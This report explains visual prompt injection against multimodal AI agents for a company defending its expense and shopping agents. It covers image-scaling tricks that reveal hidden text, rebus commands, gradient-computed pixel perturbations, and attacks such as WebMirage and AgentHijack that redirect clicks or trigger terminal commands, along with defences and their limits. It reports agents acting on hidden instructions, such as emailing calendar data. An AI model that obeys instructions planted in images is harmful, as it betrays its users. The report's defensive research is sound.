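Suppose someone uploads a picture of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels and the software reduces it to 1,024 by 1,024. Each pixel in the small image then stands for a 4-by-4 block in the original. The simplest resizing method, nearest neighbour, copies one pixel from each block and discards the other 15.

An attacker who knows which pixels survive when the image is shrunk can hide text by changing only those pixels. In a white area, where every pixel has a brightness of 255, the attacker turns the surviving pixel black (0) wherever part of a letter should be. A block with one black pixel out of 16 has an average brightness of 239, so it looks very slightly off-white in the large image, but it becomes a single black pixel in the small one. A person viewing the large image sees a nearly blank area, while the model receives the small image with black letters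 on white.

This depends on how much the image shrinks. The expense receipt from earlier shrank from 1,075 to 924 pixels wide, so nearest neighbour would keep about 74% of its pixels, leaving an attacker little room to hide text. But a 4,096 by 4,096 pixel image sent to the same tier of Claude would have to shrink to at most 1,092 pixels a side, close to the ratio in the example. Whether hidden text then appeared would depend on the resizing method.

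Bilinear resizing blends the four pixels nearest to each sampled point. Bicubic resizing uses the nearest 16 and fits smooth curves through them. Area averaging, a fourth method, takes the plain average of the block. The table gives the weights for the 4-to-1 reduction in the example. It covers common versions without anti-aliasing, an extra smoothing step that some software applies when shrinking an image.

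| Method | Pixels used from each block of 16 | Weight of each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | The middle 4 | 0.25 |
| Bicubic | All 16 | 0.316 for the middle 4, −0.035 for the 8 along the edges, 0.004 for the 4 corners |
| Area averaging | All 16 | 0.0625 |

Hidden text is easier to spot in the original image when the attack targets bilinear resizing rather than bicubic. With bilinear resizing, producing one black pixel in the small image requires blackening four of the 16 pixels in the corresponding block, which lowers the block's average brightness to 191, a visible grey. Bicubic resizing uses all 16 pixels, but the middle four have the most influence. The other weights add up to a negative number, so white pixels around the middle make the result darker, and the attacker only has to turn the middle four dark grey (about 54). The block's average is then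 205, which is less conspicuous. Area averaging closes this particular gap because the resulting pixel can't be darker than the block's average.

Researchers first used the trick to fool image classifiers. Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, credit Xiao and colleagues with the foundational work in 2019. Their attack made one picture turn into another when shrunk, and it worked against commercial cloud services as well as their own models. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues traced the cause to the way resizing combines sampling with smoothing. If the smoothing doesn't cover every pixel that the sampling skips, an attacker can exploit the gap. According to *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), the attack succeeds only if the altered picture looks like the original at full size and closely matches the attacker's chosen picture after shrinking.

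According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), an attacker needs to know only the resizing method and the final size. *Decamouflage* (2020) contrasts image-scaling attacks with adversarial perturbations, which an attacker has to compute for a particular model or refine over many queries to it. Upgrading the model but keeping the same resizing software therefore leaves the scaling part of the attack intact.

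In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits replaced the second picture with written instructions. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes how the company's researchers first worked out each product's resizing method by sending in test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and examining the distortions. They then prepared pictures with large dark areas. For bicubic resizing, they brightened the pixels with the most weight, so that when the picture shrank, the dark background turned red and the letters stayed black.

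The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which the researchers had connected to Zapier, a service that links applications. When a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, shrinking it revealed hidden text that made the assistant email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker without asking for approval. The hidden text also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's Vertex AI and another company's product, Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original picture instead of the shrunken one, so even a careful user would not have seen the text.

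Google replied that this was not a vulnerability in its default, secure configuration, because the user first has to override safety settings, according to *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, AllMind AI's summary of press coverage. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration for Zapier's connector, which marks the connector as trusted in Gemini CLI's settings and so approves all its actions automatically. The two accounts are compatible, because a connector's default can override Google's. An employee who follows the connector's setup guide might never realise that they have switched off a safeguard. Google has a fair point about the stolen calendar data, which an approval prompt might have protected. But the setting doesn't change the model's input, which would include the hidden text either way.

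Later studies tried to make such attacks stronger. Zeeshan and Satti repeatedly adjusted images based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and report success rates of 87% and 91% for two ways of doing this, compared with an average of 32.1% for fixed images. These numbers deserve little weight because the study used 20 images and one model, its abstract gives 84.5% instead, and its timings are inconsistent. At 26 seconds per call, the average of 23 rounds would take about ten minutes, but the paper reports two.

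In November, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) published a more careful test in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They trained an image generator to build letters out of light and dark shapes in busy scenes, such as foliage or woven fabric. At full size the detail obscures the letters. When the picture shrinks, the detail disappears and the shapes remain, much as they might for someone who steps back from the picture. The method therefore doesn't depend on which pixels survive the shrinking.

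They made 300 such images, each 512 by 512 pixels, and asked four models what text they could see. An attack succeeded if the model missed the instruction at full size and found it in the reduced copy. At 64 by 64 pixels the average success rate was 58.75%, with little difference between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash. At 128 by 128 it was 17.68%, and at 336 by 336 it was 5.60%. Few systems would shrink a whole document to 64 pixels, but a small product photo inside a reduced screenshot might get that small, so the company's shopping agent is more exposed than its expense checker.

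A model can detect a hidden instruction without following it. In a test with web agents, Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases and took a relevant harmful action in 4.00%, compared with 2.33% in the baseline condition. Across 300 cases, the attack therefore added about five harmful actions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Symbols instead of words

Pictures can convey instructions without words. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes experiments by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The team gave models rows of pictures that worked as a rebus. A printer, a waving person and a globe led a model to write a program that prints "Hello, World". A cat followed by a document stood for displaying a file with the Unix command "cat", and a rubbish bin followed by a document stood for deleting one.

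These pictures contain no letters, so OCR finds no text for a keyword filter to check. NVIDIA connects the problem to models such as Meta's Llama 4, which process image and text vectors together from the start, and to training that rewards models for solving visual puzzles. If that explanation is right, better reasoning could make a model more vulnerable to this kind of instruction.

The post shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rates, and its examples are short, generic commands. An attacker who wants last month's invoices emailed to them would struggle to draw the email address as a rebus. They could type the address beside the symbols, but OCR would then return only the address and no instruction, so the text could pass for part of a business card.

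### What the results say about newer models

Many of the models in these studies are from earlier generations: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude-3 Opus, Claude-3.5 Sonnet, Reka Core and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 64% figure is therefore not a sound estimate of the risk of a system bought today. The tests by DeepKeep and by Zhao and colleagues include models from the generation after these. In the document test by Zhang and colleagues, which used legible text, the recent models ranged from never following the injected command to following it in most cases. None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra.

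A model's age affects both whether it reads the hidden text and whether it acts on what it has read. The web-agent results from Zhao and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Gemini-3-Flash, the newer of the two agents, reported the hidden text in 67.67% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 30.33%. Gemini both reported the text and took the harmful action in 4.00% of cases, and GPT-4o did both in 3.67%. Gemini therefore acted on about 6% of the instructions it reported, and GPT-4o on about 12%.

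With only 11 or 12 harmful actions per model, that difference could be due to chance. It does show how progress can help either side, since better image reading helps the attacker and better judgement helps the defender. A company that changes models should test both steps again, because a low overall rate might come from a model that couldn't read the test image, and it wouldn't apply to a newer version that can.

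### View the exact image the model received

The first check is to save the image after all preprocessing and look at that copy. Trail of Bits recommends that every product show users a preview of what the model receives, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. Many products don't, and when the provider shrinks the image on its own servers, the customer can't save the result.

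The company can avoid this by shrinking images itself to a size that the provider will accept unchanged, so that it has a copy of exactly what it sent. Whoever inspects the copy should view it at 100%, because a viewer that fits an image to the window resizes it again, possibly with a different method. The saved copy should also have no transparency. A viewer may show a transparent background as white while preprocessing fills it with black, so the model could read white text that the person can't see.

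This check reveals text that appears when an image is shrunk, but only if someone looks. It misses nearly white text on a white background, and a person might see a rebus without recognising it as a command. People also can't inspect every image when an inbox may receive thousands of logos a week. Human inspection makes more sense for investigating an incident, or for approving an image just before the agent does something expensive.

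### Limit dimensions instead of resizing

Trail of Bits advises against shrinking images and recommends rejecting any that are larger than the model accepts. If senders shrink their own images, any text that shrinking reveals is already in the file when the company's scanner receives it.

Having to shrink images first would be a considerable inconvenience for employees submitting receipts, because phone photos are often about 4,000 pixels wide. The expense app could shrink the photo on the phone and show the employee the result before submission. This would give an honest employee a chance to notice the extra words in a dishonest shop's receipt, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest employee from submitting one.

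Switching to area averaging would defeat the example with black pixels, but Trail of Bits warns against relying on whichever resizing method seems least vulnerable. Results from Zhao and colleagues support this warning. In a separate test of defences, their attack succeeded 68% of the time without any defence and 67% with area averaging. Smoothing the image or compressing it as a JPEG made no real difference either. *Decamouflage* notes that the earlier defences by Quiring and colleagues could be incompatible with existing resizing software or reduce image quality.

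A size limit misses attacks that don't depend on shrinking the image, including those that use legible text, faint text or symbols. It also doesn't help with screenshots unless the company keeps the agent's browser window small enough that its screenshots never need shrinking.

### Compare several sizes

When a system has to shrink images, software can check whether shrinking changes what they show. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* describes an early detector that shrinks a picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. An ordinary photo comes back slightly blurred, but one with hidden content comes back looking like a different picture.

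ScaleGuard, which Zhao and colleagues developed, compares text instead. It reads the text in the 512-pixel image and in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three resizing methods, and rejects the image if words consistently appear in the smaller versions but not in the large one. It flagged 28 of 70 attack images, a true positive rate of 40%. Those 28 included most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so attack success fell from 61.4% to 24.3%. The researchers then gave the attacker access to the detector and one chance to retrain the image generator. The true positive rate dropped to 27.5%, but ScaleGuard still reduced attack success from 42.5% to 15.0%.

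ScaleGuard raised no false alarms on 70 harmless images. With a sample that small, the real false alarm rate could be about 4%, which would mean 20 harmless pictures blocked a day at a company that receives 500. Each picture also needs ten readings, and the researchers don't report how long these take. The detector would miss the banner because its words are legible at every size, which leaves no difference to detect.

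### Raise the contrast, then run OCR

Faint text is hard to hide from software that looks for it. Even "white on white" text has to be slightly off-white, because letters in exactly the background colour would leave no trace in the pixels for the model to read. Software can enlarge that difference by increasing the contrast. For example, if a patch of the picture contains only brightness values from 200 to 220, stretching that range to 0 to 255 turns a barely visible difference into black and white, which OCR can read much more easily.

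Stretching the contrast across the whole picture has no effect if it already contains one black and one white pixel, so the software has to work on small patches. It should also examine the red, green and blue values separately. Pale blue and yellow can have nearly the same brightness, so a scanner that first converts the picture to grey may erase the kind of text that Brave used. OCR has to run on the image that the model will receive. In the worked example, a mail gateway that scans the original attachment would find no readable text, because the letters appear only when the picture is shrunk.

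Stronger contrast also amplifies paper texture and compression marks, so OCR will sometimes detect letters where there are none. Even when OCR reads hidden text correctly, the words may look like any other sentence about an invoice. The text's faintness is often the useful signal, because an honest supplier has little reason to print a sentence that customers can't see. Watermarks and security paper will still cause some false alarms.

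Higher contrast doesn't straighten skewed letters, so DeepKeep's second method could still defeat OCR, and a rebus gets past it too. A second multimodal model can catch some of these attacks if the company asks it to list every word and request it finds in the image. *Image-based Prompt Injection* suggests giving the main model only a cleaned-up description of the image. But the model that writes the description might copy the attacker's instruction into it. The main model would then receive the instruction as typed text, which models are more inclined to follow. The description therefore needs the same text filtering as the body of an email. Even with that filtering, both NVIDIA and Trail of Bits would require a person's confirmation before an agent takes a sensitive action.

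## Checking for pixel changes computed to mislead a model

An image can also mislead a model without containing any words or symbols. In an adversarial perturbation, the attacker shifts thousands of pixel values by small amounts, so raising the contrast and running OCR would usually reveal only noise. Computing these changes requires much more knowledge of the model than typing small print into a banner. The risk to the company therefore depends on whether changes computed on one model also work on another.

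### How an attacker computes the changes

Suppose a seller of office chairs wants the company's shopping agent to choose its chair. The seller controls the product photo, and the agent runs on a model whose parameters anyone can download. Write x for the photo's pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and δ for the changes to them. The seller has to solve this problem:

minimise L(x + δ, y*) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

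Here y* is the output the seller wants, such as a command to click on the chair. L is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces y*, so a lower loss means that output is more likely. ε is the most that any single value may change. Many studies set it at 16/255, so a colour value stored as a whole number from 0 to 255 can change by at most 16.

The usual method is projected gradient descent. The seller runs the photo through the model and computes the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. Each value then moves one small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a step takes a value past the bound, the program sets it back to the bound, which is the "projection". The seller then computes a new gradient from the altered photo and repeats. In symbols, each round replaces δ with

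clip(δ − α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

where ∇L is the gradient, "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, and α is the size of a step. A further clip keeps x + δ between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image. Ding and colleagues, whose attack combines a perturbation with a faint text overlay, use steps of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, a bound of 16 and 300 rounds. (They add each step instead of subtracting it, because they maximise a similarity.) A value can reach its limit in 16 rounds, so the remaining rounds mostly correct the directions.

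A simple linear model shows why such small changes can matter. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, so that each change pushes the score up. The total increase is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. If the mean size is 0.001, that comes to

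16/255 × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 9.4

although no value has changed by more than 6.3% of its range. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two answers, an increase of 9.4 can take the attacker's answer from a probability of 0.9% to 99.1%. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.02 if the weights are all of equal size, because the pushes up and down nearly cancel.

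Real models aren't linear, so the best direction changes as the image changes, and the attacker needs many small steps. The example also shows why an attacker wants a large picture. If the attacker controls only a tenth of the pixels, the same calculation gives an increase of 0.94.

### From a wrong label to a chosen answer

A multimodal model writes whole answers, so an attacker can aim for more than the wrong labels of the early attacks on classifiers.

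In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures so that a model would still describe them correctly but with a slant. Their method builds on soft prompts, which are vectors that a developer adds to a language model's input to steer its answers. An outsider can't enter vectors directly, but the vision encoder turns pixels into vectors, so a suitably altered picture can steer the answers in the same way. The researchers optimised each picture to make the model's answers both fit what the picture showed and follow a hidden instruction.

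One picture was a chart of a falling share price. When asked how the drop might affect investors' confidence, the open model LLaVA normally said it could do harm. When the chart carried a hidden instruction to be positive, LLaVA called the drop an opportunity to buy at a lower price. Other versions made it promote a cryptocurrency or add a malicious web address. The person asking gets a relevant, fluent answer and has little reason to suspect the chart. The attack also worked on models that couldn't read plain black text on a white background, so being poor at reading text in images doesn't protect a model.

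Ding and colleagues tried to make closed commercial models produce a particular sentence, such as an instruction to search for a conference website. They computed the pixel changes using three public vision encoders and counted an attack as successful if another model scored the output's similarity to the target sentence higher than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 images, the attack succeeded 74% of the time on GPT-4o, 53% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 2.5 and 7% on Claude 4.5. A threshold of 0.3 is lenient when the target is an exact sentence. GPT-4o's average similarity was 0.339 over all images, so its successful outputs can't have averaged more than about 0.46. The attack controlled the output much more closely when the models answered questions and the target was "None of the above". GPT-4o gave that answer 82% of the time, with an average similarity of 0.82.

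A perturbation can also make the model answer a different question, so a user who asks about a bus might get an answer about a sheep. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, CrossMPI, in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack*. They first looked for the layers where the user's question begins to affect how the model represents the picture, which were layers 13 to 15 in one version of the open model MiniGPT-4. They then adjusted the picture until the model's internal state in those layers resembled its state when answering a different question about a different picture.

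CrossMPI succeeded 66.36% of the time on average against six open models. That average uses only the result from the source model that worked best for each target, and a real attacker might not know which one to pick. Success was much lower on Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the six, at 13% to 29%. The test used simple questions about animals and objects, so it doesn't show that the attack could make an assistant forward a particular file.

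### From an answer to a click

The chair seller needs the agent to click on a product, and influencing the model's answer may not achieve that. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents an attack, WebMirage, and follows it through to the click. The attacker controls one picture on a page, such as a product thumbnail, and can't change the page's code, the user's request or the agent.

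The agents in this study are browser-use agents, whose software labels every clickable element on the page. The model's reply may contain several sentences of reasoning before a command such as "Click [3]". A short program extracts the command and discards the rest. The software then finds the element labeled 3 on that page, and the browser clicks it.

An attack can fail at any of these points. A model might describe the seller's chair favorably in its reasoning and then click on a different one. The shop might list the products in a different order on the next visit, so that label 3 marks a competitor's product.

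Han and colleagues reran three earlier attacks and counted a success only when the browser clicked on the attacker's item. An attack that adds written instructions to the item's text succeeded 5% to 10% of the time, depending on the agent. One that alters the picture to change the model's caption or reasoning succeeded 9% to 16% of the time. The most successful, Chameleon, averaged 17.4%. Its developers allowed for changing surroundings, but the attack always targets the same label, which may belong to a different product when the page changes. It is also optimised to control the model's entire reply, and Han and colleagues found that this optimisation converges poorly.

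WebMirage addresses both problems. It finds the positions on a page that hold the same kind of item at a similar size, and generates many versions of the page with the attacker's picture in different positions among different competitors. For each version it also works out the correct label again. The seller's problem becomes

minimise the average of L(page(x + δ, k, z), "click label(k)") over positions k and competing pictures z

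so a single altered photo has to work on all of these pages. The researchers then traced the agent's source code to find which words of a reply actually reach the browser, and optimised only those. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. Because WebMirage reached 70.4% even without that step, most of its lead over Chameleon probably comes from the varied pages and updated labels.

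The 91.9% success rate is an average over four agent set-ups, tested on 2,250 tasks from 13 public websites and a test shop. The researchers kept only tasks in which the agent, without an attack, finished the job and chose an item other than the attacker's target, so every success means the attack changed the agent's choice. WebMirage had already used these page arrangements to compute the picture. On new arrangements, success fell by 2 to 5 percentage points for shopping, accommodation and tutoring sites, and by 5 to 8 points for home services, where success was already lower and the thumbnails are often smaller. In a harder shopping test, with new competitors and three changes of position, the success rate was still 80.0%.

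Most of the changed clicks led to a purchase or booking. In one of the four set-ups, the attack changed the click in 90.0% of tasks, and in 86.9% the agent went on to buy, book or hire. The agent rarely clicked the altered picture when the item was irrelevant to the request (1.8% to 3.0% of such decisions). So the altered photo helps the seller's chair beat other chairs, but seldom makes an agent buy a chair when someone asked for paper. The loss is hard for the company to notice because the order matches the request and the log shows a normal purchase, though from a supplier that shouldn't have won.

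All of this assumes a white-box attack. The attacker has the agent's code and the model's parameters while computing the picture, but can't access the running agent. The six models are open, and several are from 2023 and 2024. To avoid uploading anything harmful, the researchers swapped the pictures inside their own browser, so the 91.9% doesn't reflect the effect of any cropping or compression that a real shop would apply to an upload.

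### Adverts and terminal commands

An attacker doesn't have to be one of the sellers on the page. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker an advert-sized space of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of the screenshot, on an otherwise trustworthy page.

They explain the attack's success by the way a model distributes attention. The model gives each part of its input a score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

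wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Because the total is fixed, a higher weight for the advert leaves less for the rest of the page. Suppose the screenshot has 1,000 visual tokens with equal scores, and 100 of them belong to the advert. The advert then gets 10% of the weight. If the attacker raises its scores by 5, its share rises to 94%. A small picture can therefore have far more influence than one would expect from the linear example.

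MIRAGE uses an image generator to redraw the advert slightly, then perturbs the darkest 30% of its pixels, where people are less likely to notice the change. On 163 tasks, the agent SeeAct chose both the action and the page element the attacker wanted in 70% to 97% of cases, depending on its underlying model. Computing each picture took about an hour. The tasks used saved web pages, so these figures measure the agent's choices, not completed purchases.

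Dai and colleagues also asked 30 people which of two screenshots looked malicious, one altered by MIRAGE and the other by an older attack. The participants picked the MIRAGE version in 22 of 300 comparisons. MIRAGE was therefore less conspicuous than the older attacks, some of which put visible text or pop-ups on the page, but these comparisons didn't test whether people would notice it next to an unaltered page.

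*MissClick* (2026) includes examples of attacks on agents that click on coordinates, in which an altered screenshot moves the click from the correct button to an area the attacker chose.

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a picture on a web page could make a computer-use agent run terminal commands, such as copying a private key or stopping a service. They placed a 700 by 500 pixel picture on pages that the agent visited during a harmless task, and changed the picture's pixel values by up to about 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. Across 600 runs with five models, the model wrote the attacker's text in 84.5% of cases. The agent's software recognised the text as the action the attacker intended in 47.0%, and the computer's files or services actually changed in 20.3%.

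The gap was largest for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which produced the attacker's text every time but never caused the intended damage. Qwen3.5-4B produced the text in 89.2% of cases and caused the damage in 55.8%. A test that examines only the model's text would therefore overstate the danger of every agent in the study, though by very different amounts. The harmless tasks all required a terminal, which probably made the commands easier to trigger than they would be for a shopping agent without one.

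Liu and colleagues also found that their picture, which they had computed for one fixed position, worked there in 11 of 12 attempts but in none of 96 attempts across eight other positions. Moving a picture is still not a reliable defence, because attackers can prepare for it. Han and colleagues did so, and WebMirage's pictures kept working after a move.

### Attacks without the model's parameters

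Most of these attackers had the parameters of the model they attacked. Against a closed commercial model, they would have to compute the pixel changes on another model and rely on them transferring.

In 2024 there was good reason to think that a picture computed to mislead one model wouldn't work on others. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 open models to study pictures that make a model comply with harmful requests. A picture always worked on the model they computed it for, but had almost no effect on others, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. A picture computed against eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

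The exceptions were near-copies of the attacked model. When two models had the same starting point and one had extra training data, the attack raised the share of answers that were both harmful and useful from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the other model, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Attacking eight models closely related to a target at the same time worked almost as well on the target as attacking it directly. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that they hadn't proved transfer impossible.

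Newer studies report much more transfer, but most of them test the easier task of making the model describe one picture as another. The altered photo only has to resemble the target picture to a vision encoder, and a photo that does so for a public encoder may well do so for a closed one. A jailbreak is harder because the picture has to influence the language model through an entire harmful answer.

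There is strong evidence that attacks on picture descriptions transfer to current closed models. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (May 2026), the success rate was 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, so the newer version was no safer. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 pairs of pictures. The attacks don't need special access to the model. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered photo of a panda as a dog when the researchers used the ordinary browser versions.

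An attacker may not need to compute a new perturbation for each photo. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) tested a single perturbation per target on photos not used to compute it. These perturbations succeeded 61.7% of the time on GPT-4o and 56.7% on Gemini 2.0.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as a match. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes results for a strict standard, which requires a similarity of at least 0.9 between the descriptions. Under that standard, attacks succeeded 3% to 5% of the time on the GPT and Gemini models and 12% to 15% of the time on the Claude models. An attacker is much more likely to get a model to mention a dog than to get it to describe a particular breed in a particular place.

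*Seeing No Evil* (2026) is the closest comparison with the 2024 failures and also concerns harmful requests. Its pictures, computed on the open model Qwen-VL with a bound of 32/255 on pixel changes, succeeded on average 17.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. An older method succeeded 6% to 12% of the time. Jailbreak pictures can therefore transfer to other models, but transfer was unreliable on these now-old models, even with twice the usual bound.

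The evidence of transfer is even weaker for agents. When Han and colleagues tried WebMirage's pictures on a different family of models, the success rate fell to between 4.5% and 23.8%. It stayed between 81.2% and 93.5% across closely related models, such as successive versions or fine-tuned variants. Those pictures transferred better than the ones Schaeffer and colleagues tested between near-copies, perhaps because an attacker needs to control only a few tokens to cause a click. Dai and colleagues list closed models as a limitation of MIRAGE, and Liu and colleagues computed each AgentHijack picture using the model they attacked.

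If the company uses a closed commercial model, it should therefore expect that a skilled attacker can make the model misdescribe a photo. The attacker is much less likely to get the model to produce a specific click or command, though a related open model could help them if one exists. If the company runs an open model, it should assume a white-box attack. Fine-tuning the model and keeping the new parameters secret wouldn't reduce the risk much, since WebMirage's pictures also worked on fine-tuned variants.

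### Compression, blur and noise

An obvious defense is to alter the pixels before the model receives them, in the hope of disrupting the attacker's changes while keeping the picture recognizable. Han and colleagues tried this on WebMirage by applying the same alteration to every product image on the page.

| Treatment | Correct choices without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 91.9% |
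| Slight blur | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Random noise up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The first row starts at 100% because the researchers kept only tasks that the agent completed without an attack. Blur didn't make the agent fail any ordinary tasks here, but it stopped few attacks. The stronger noise halved the attack's success rate but made the agent fail four in ten ordinary tasks.

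The company could instead use the same treatments for detection, by running the model on both the original image and a treated copy and flagging any case where the two decisions differ. In the table, JPEG compression stopped about 17 of every 92 successful attacks, which suggests this check would catch roughly 18% of them, with a false alarm rate of around 11%. Blur would catch about 10%, with hardly any false alarms. Neither is good enough to rely on, and both require running the model a second time.

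JPEG compression worked much better against CrossMPI. Without a defence, CrossMPI's pictures succeeded at least 90% of the time on five models in a test with everyday photographs. Compression reduced this to between 6% and 13%. The two studies used different models, goals and possibly compression settings, so a vendor's claim that recompression removes perturbations may be true of one attack and false of another. Yang and colleagues also prepared their pictures to survive other distortions but not JPEG compression, which an adaptive attack could include.

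### Random resizing and smoothing

Random resizing changes the picture's size slightly and adds a border of random width, so the attacker can't predict which pixels will end up in which patch. In the same CrossMPI test, it cut the attack's success rate to between 5% and 25%, a large reduction, especially since the attackers had prepared for changes of scale. But random resizing can also shrink the small print on a receipt. Shrinking an image can also make hidden text appear, as described earlier, which is a reason to keep a copy of each resized version.

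Smoothing here means asking the model about several randomly altered copies of an image and combining the answers, not smoothing the pixels. A perturbation has to work on most of the copies to change the combined answer. Yang and colleagues tested a version called SmoothVLM, which hides random parts of each copy. It was usually the best of their five defences, with attack success at or below 1% on everyday photographs and below 10% even on pictures containing text.

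The comparison doesn't include how well the protected models answered ordinary questions, which a buyer would need to know. Smoothing with ten copies takes ten model calls for each picture. Hiding random parts of a receipt may also hide the total, and free-text answers are harder to combine than yes-or-no answers. Smoothing is therefore more practical for a single decision, such as whether to approve a claim, than for every screenshot in a long task.

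### Purification and adversarially trained encoders

Purification uses an image generator to redraw the picture. The software adds enough noise to drown out the perturbation, and the generator then removes the noise, which should leave a similar picture without the attacker's changes. This takes extra computing time and may alter details. Altered details hardly matter in a photo of a chair, but on a receipt the generator might turn a blurred 3 into a clean 8. Purification may also work less well on MIRAGE's adverts, because an image generator helped to produce them.

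The other approach changes the model instead of the picture. In adversarial training, developers compute perturbations during training and teach the vision encoder to give nearly the same vectors with and without them. One common form of the goal is

minimise over θ the average of max ‖f(x + δ; θ) − f₀(x)‖², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where f₀ is the original encoder and f(·; θ) is the new one with parameters θ. The inner step finds the most damaging perturbation within the bound, and the outer step adjusts the encoder to withstand it. The extra computation makes training expensive, and the resulting encoder usually loses some accuracy on ordinary pictures. Its protection is also weaker against perturbations that exceed the training bound. A customer of a closed model can't replace the encoder, so this option is open only to companies that run their own model.

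Neither Han and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested purification or adversarially trained encoders. A company considering either defense should ask for test results showing how often adaptive attacks still make an agent carry out the attacker's intended action, and how accurate the model is on the company's own receipts and screenshots with the defense in place.

### Defences that don't alter the pixels

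Tools that look for other signs of an attack did little to stop WebMirage. Its success rate was still 86.5% with a detector for injected text and 90.5% with a check for inconsistent captions. A tool that assesses the risk of each action made no difference, because clicking on a chair isn't risky. Han and colleagues then replaced the simple labels with random six-character codes, which an attacker can't predict. Attack success on shopping tasks fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agents could no longer use the labels properly and completed only 15.9% of ordinary tasks. Training a model to handle such codes might recover the lost accuracy, but nobody has established whether the codes would still protect it.

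If the company has a clean original of a suspicious picture, it can check for a perturbation directly. *MissClick* displays perturbations by subtracting the original from the altered image, multiplying the difference by ten and adding it to mid-grey. Unchanged areas appear grey, while a change of 16/255 pushes a colour value to its maximum or minimum. The two files need the same size and compression, or the result will mostly show those differences. The check is useful after an incident, for example when a manufacturer can supply its own copy of a product photo, but it can't screen pictures that have no known original.

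For routine purchases, the company may not need the pictures. An agent that compares names, prices and delivery times as text never receives the seller's altered photo, although it still has to handle instructions in the text. This doesn't work for expense receipts, because the checker has to read the image to assess the claim.

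## Checking documents, messages and code for harmful embedded media

Giving an agent text instead of pictures keeps altered pixels away from it, but the text that software extracts from a file may not match what a person sees on the page. For example, a supplier's invoice can show one total on screen while its stored text contains another. An attacker can do this without computing a perturbation or hiding faint letters from OCR.

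### One file, several readings

When an employee opens an invoice, a program draws the page by following the instructions in the file, and the employee reads the result. A text extractor collects the stored characters without drawing the page. A multimodal model given a picture of the page works from the pixels. All three usually get the same text, but most file formats can store words in places that only some of them read.

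| Where the words are | Does a person see them? | Do they reach a model that gets extracted text? | Do they reach a model that gets a picture of the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text on the page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invisible text in a PDF | No | Usually | No |
| Words inside a picture | Yes | Only if the software runs OCR | Yes |
| Web text hidden by the page's styling | No | Usually | No |
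| HTML comment | No | Only if the software keeps the page's code | No |
| Alt text, a picture's written description | Rarely | Depends on the extractor | No |
| Photo metadata | No | Only if the software reads those fields | No |

The person who approves a payment and the model that prepares it may see different content in the same document. Some services send the model both a picture of each page and the extracted text. This gives an attacker two ways to reach the model, but it also gives the model a chance to detect differences between the picture and the text.

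### PDF text layers

A PDF stores characters along with the font, size, colour and position used to draw them. One standard setting keeps characters in the file without drawing them. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists eight ways to hide text in a PDF, including white letters, tiny letters, text underneath a picture, text outside the visible page, and fonts that draw a different shape from the stored character.

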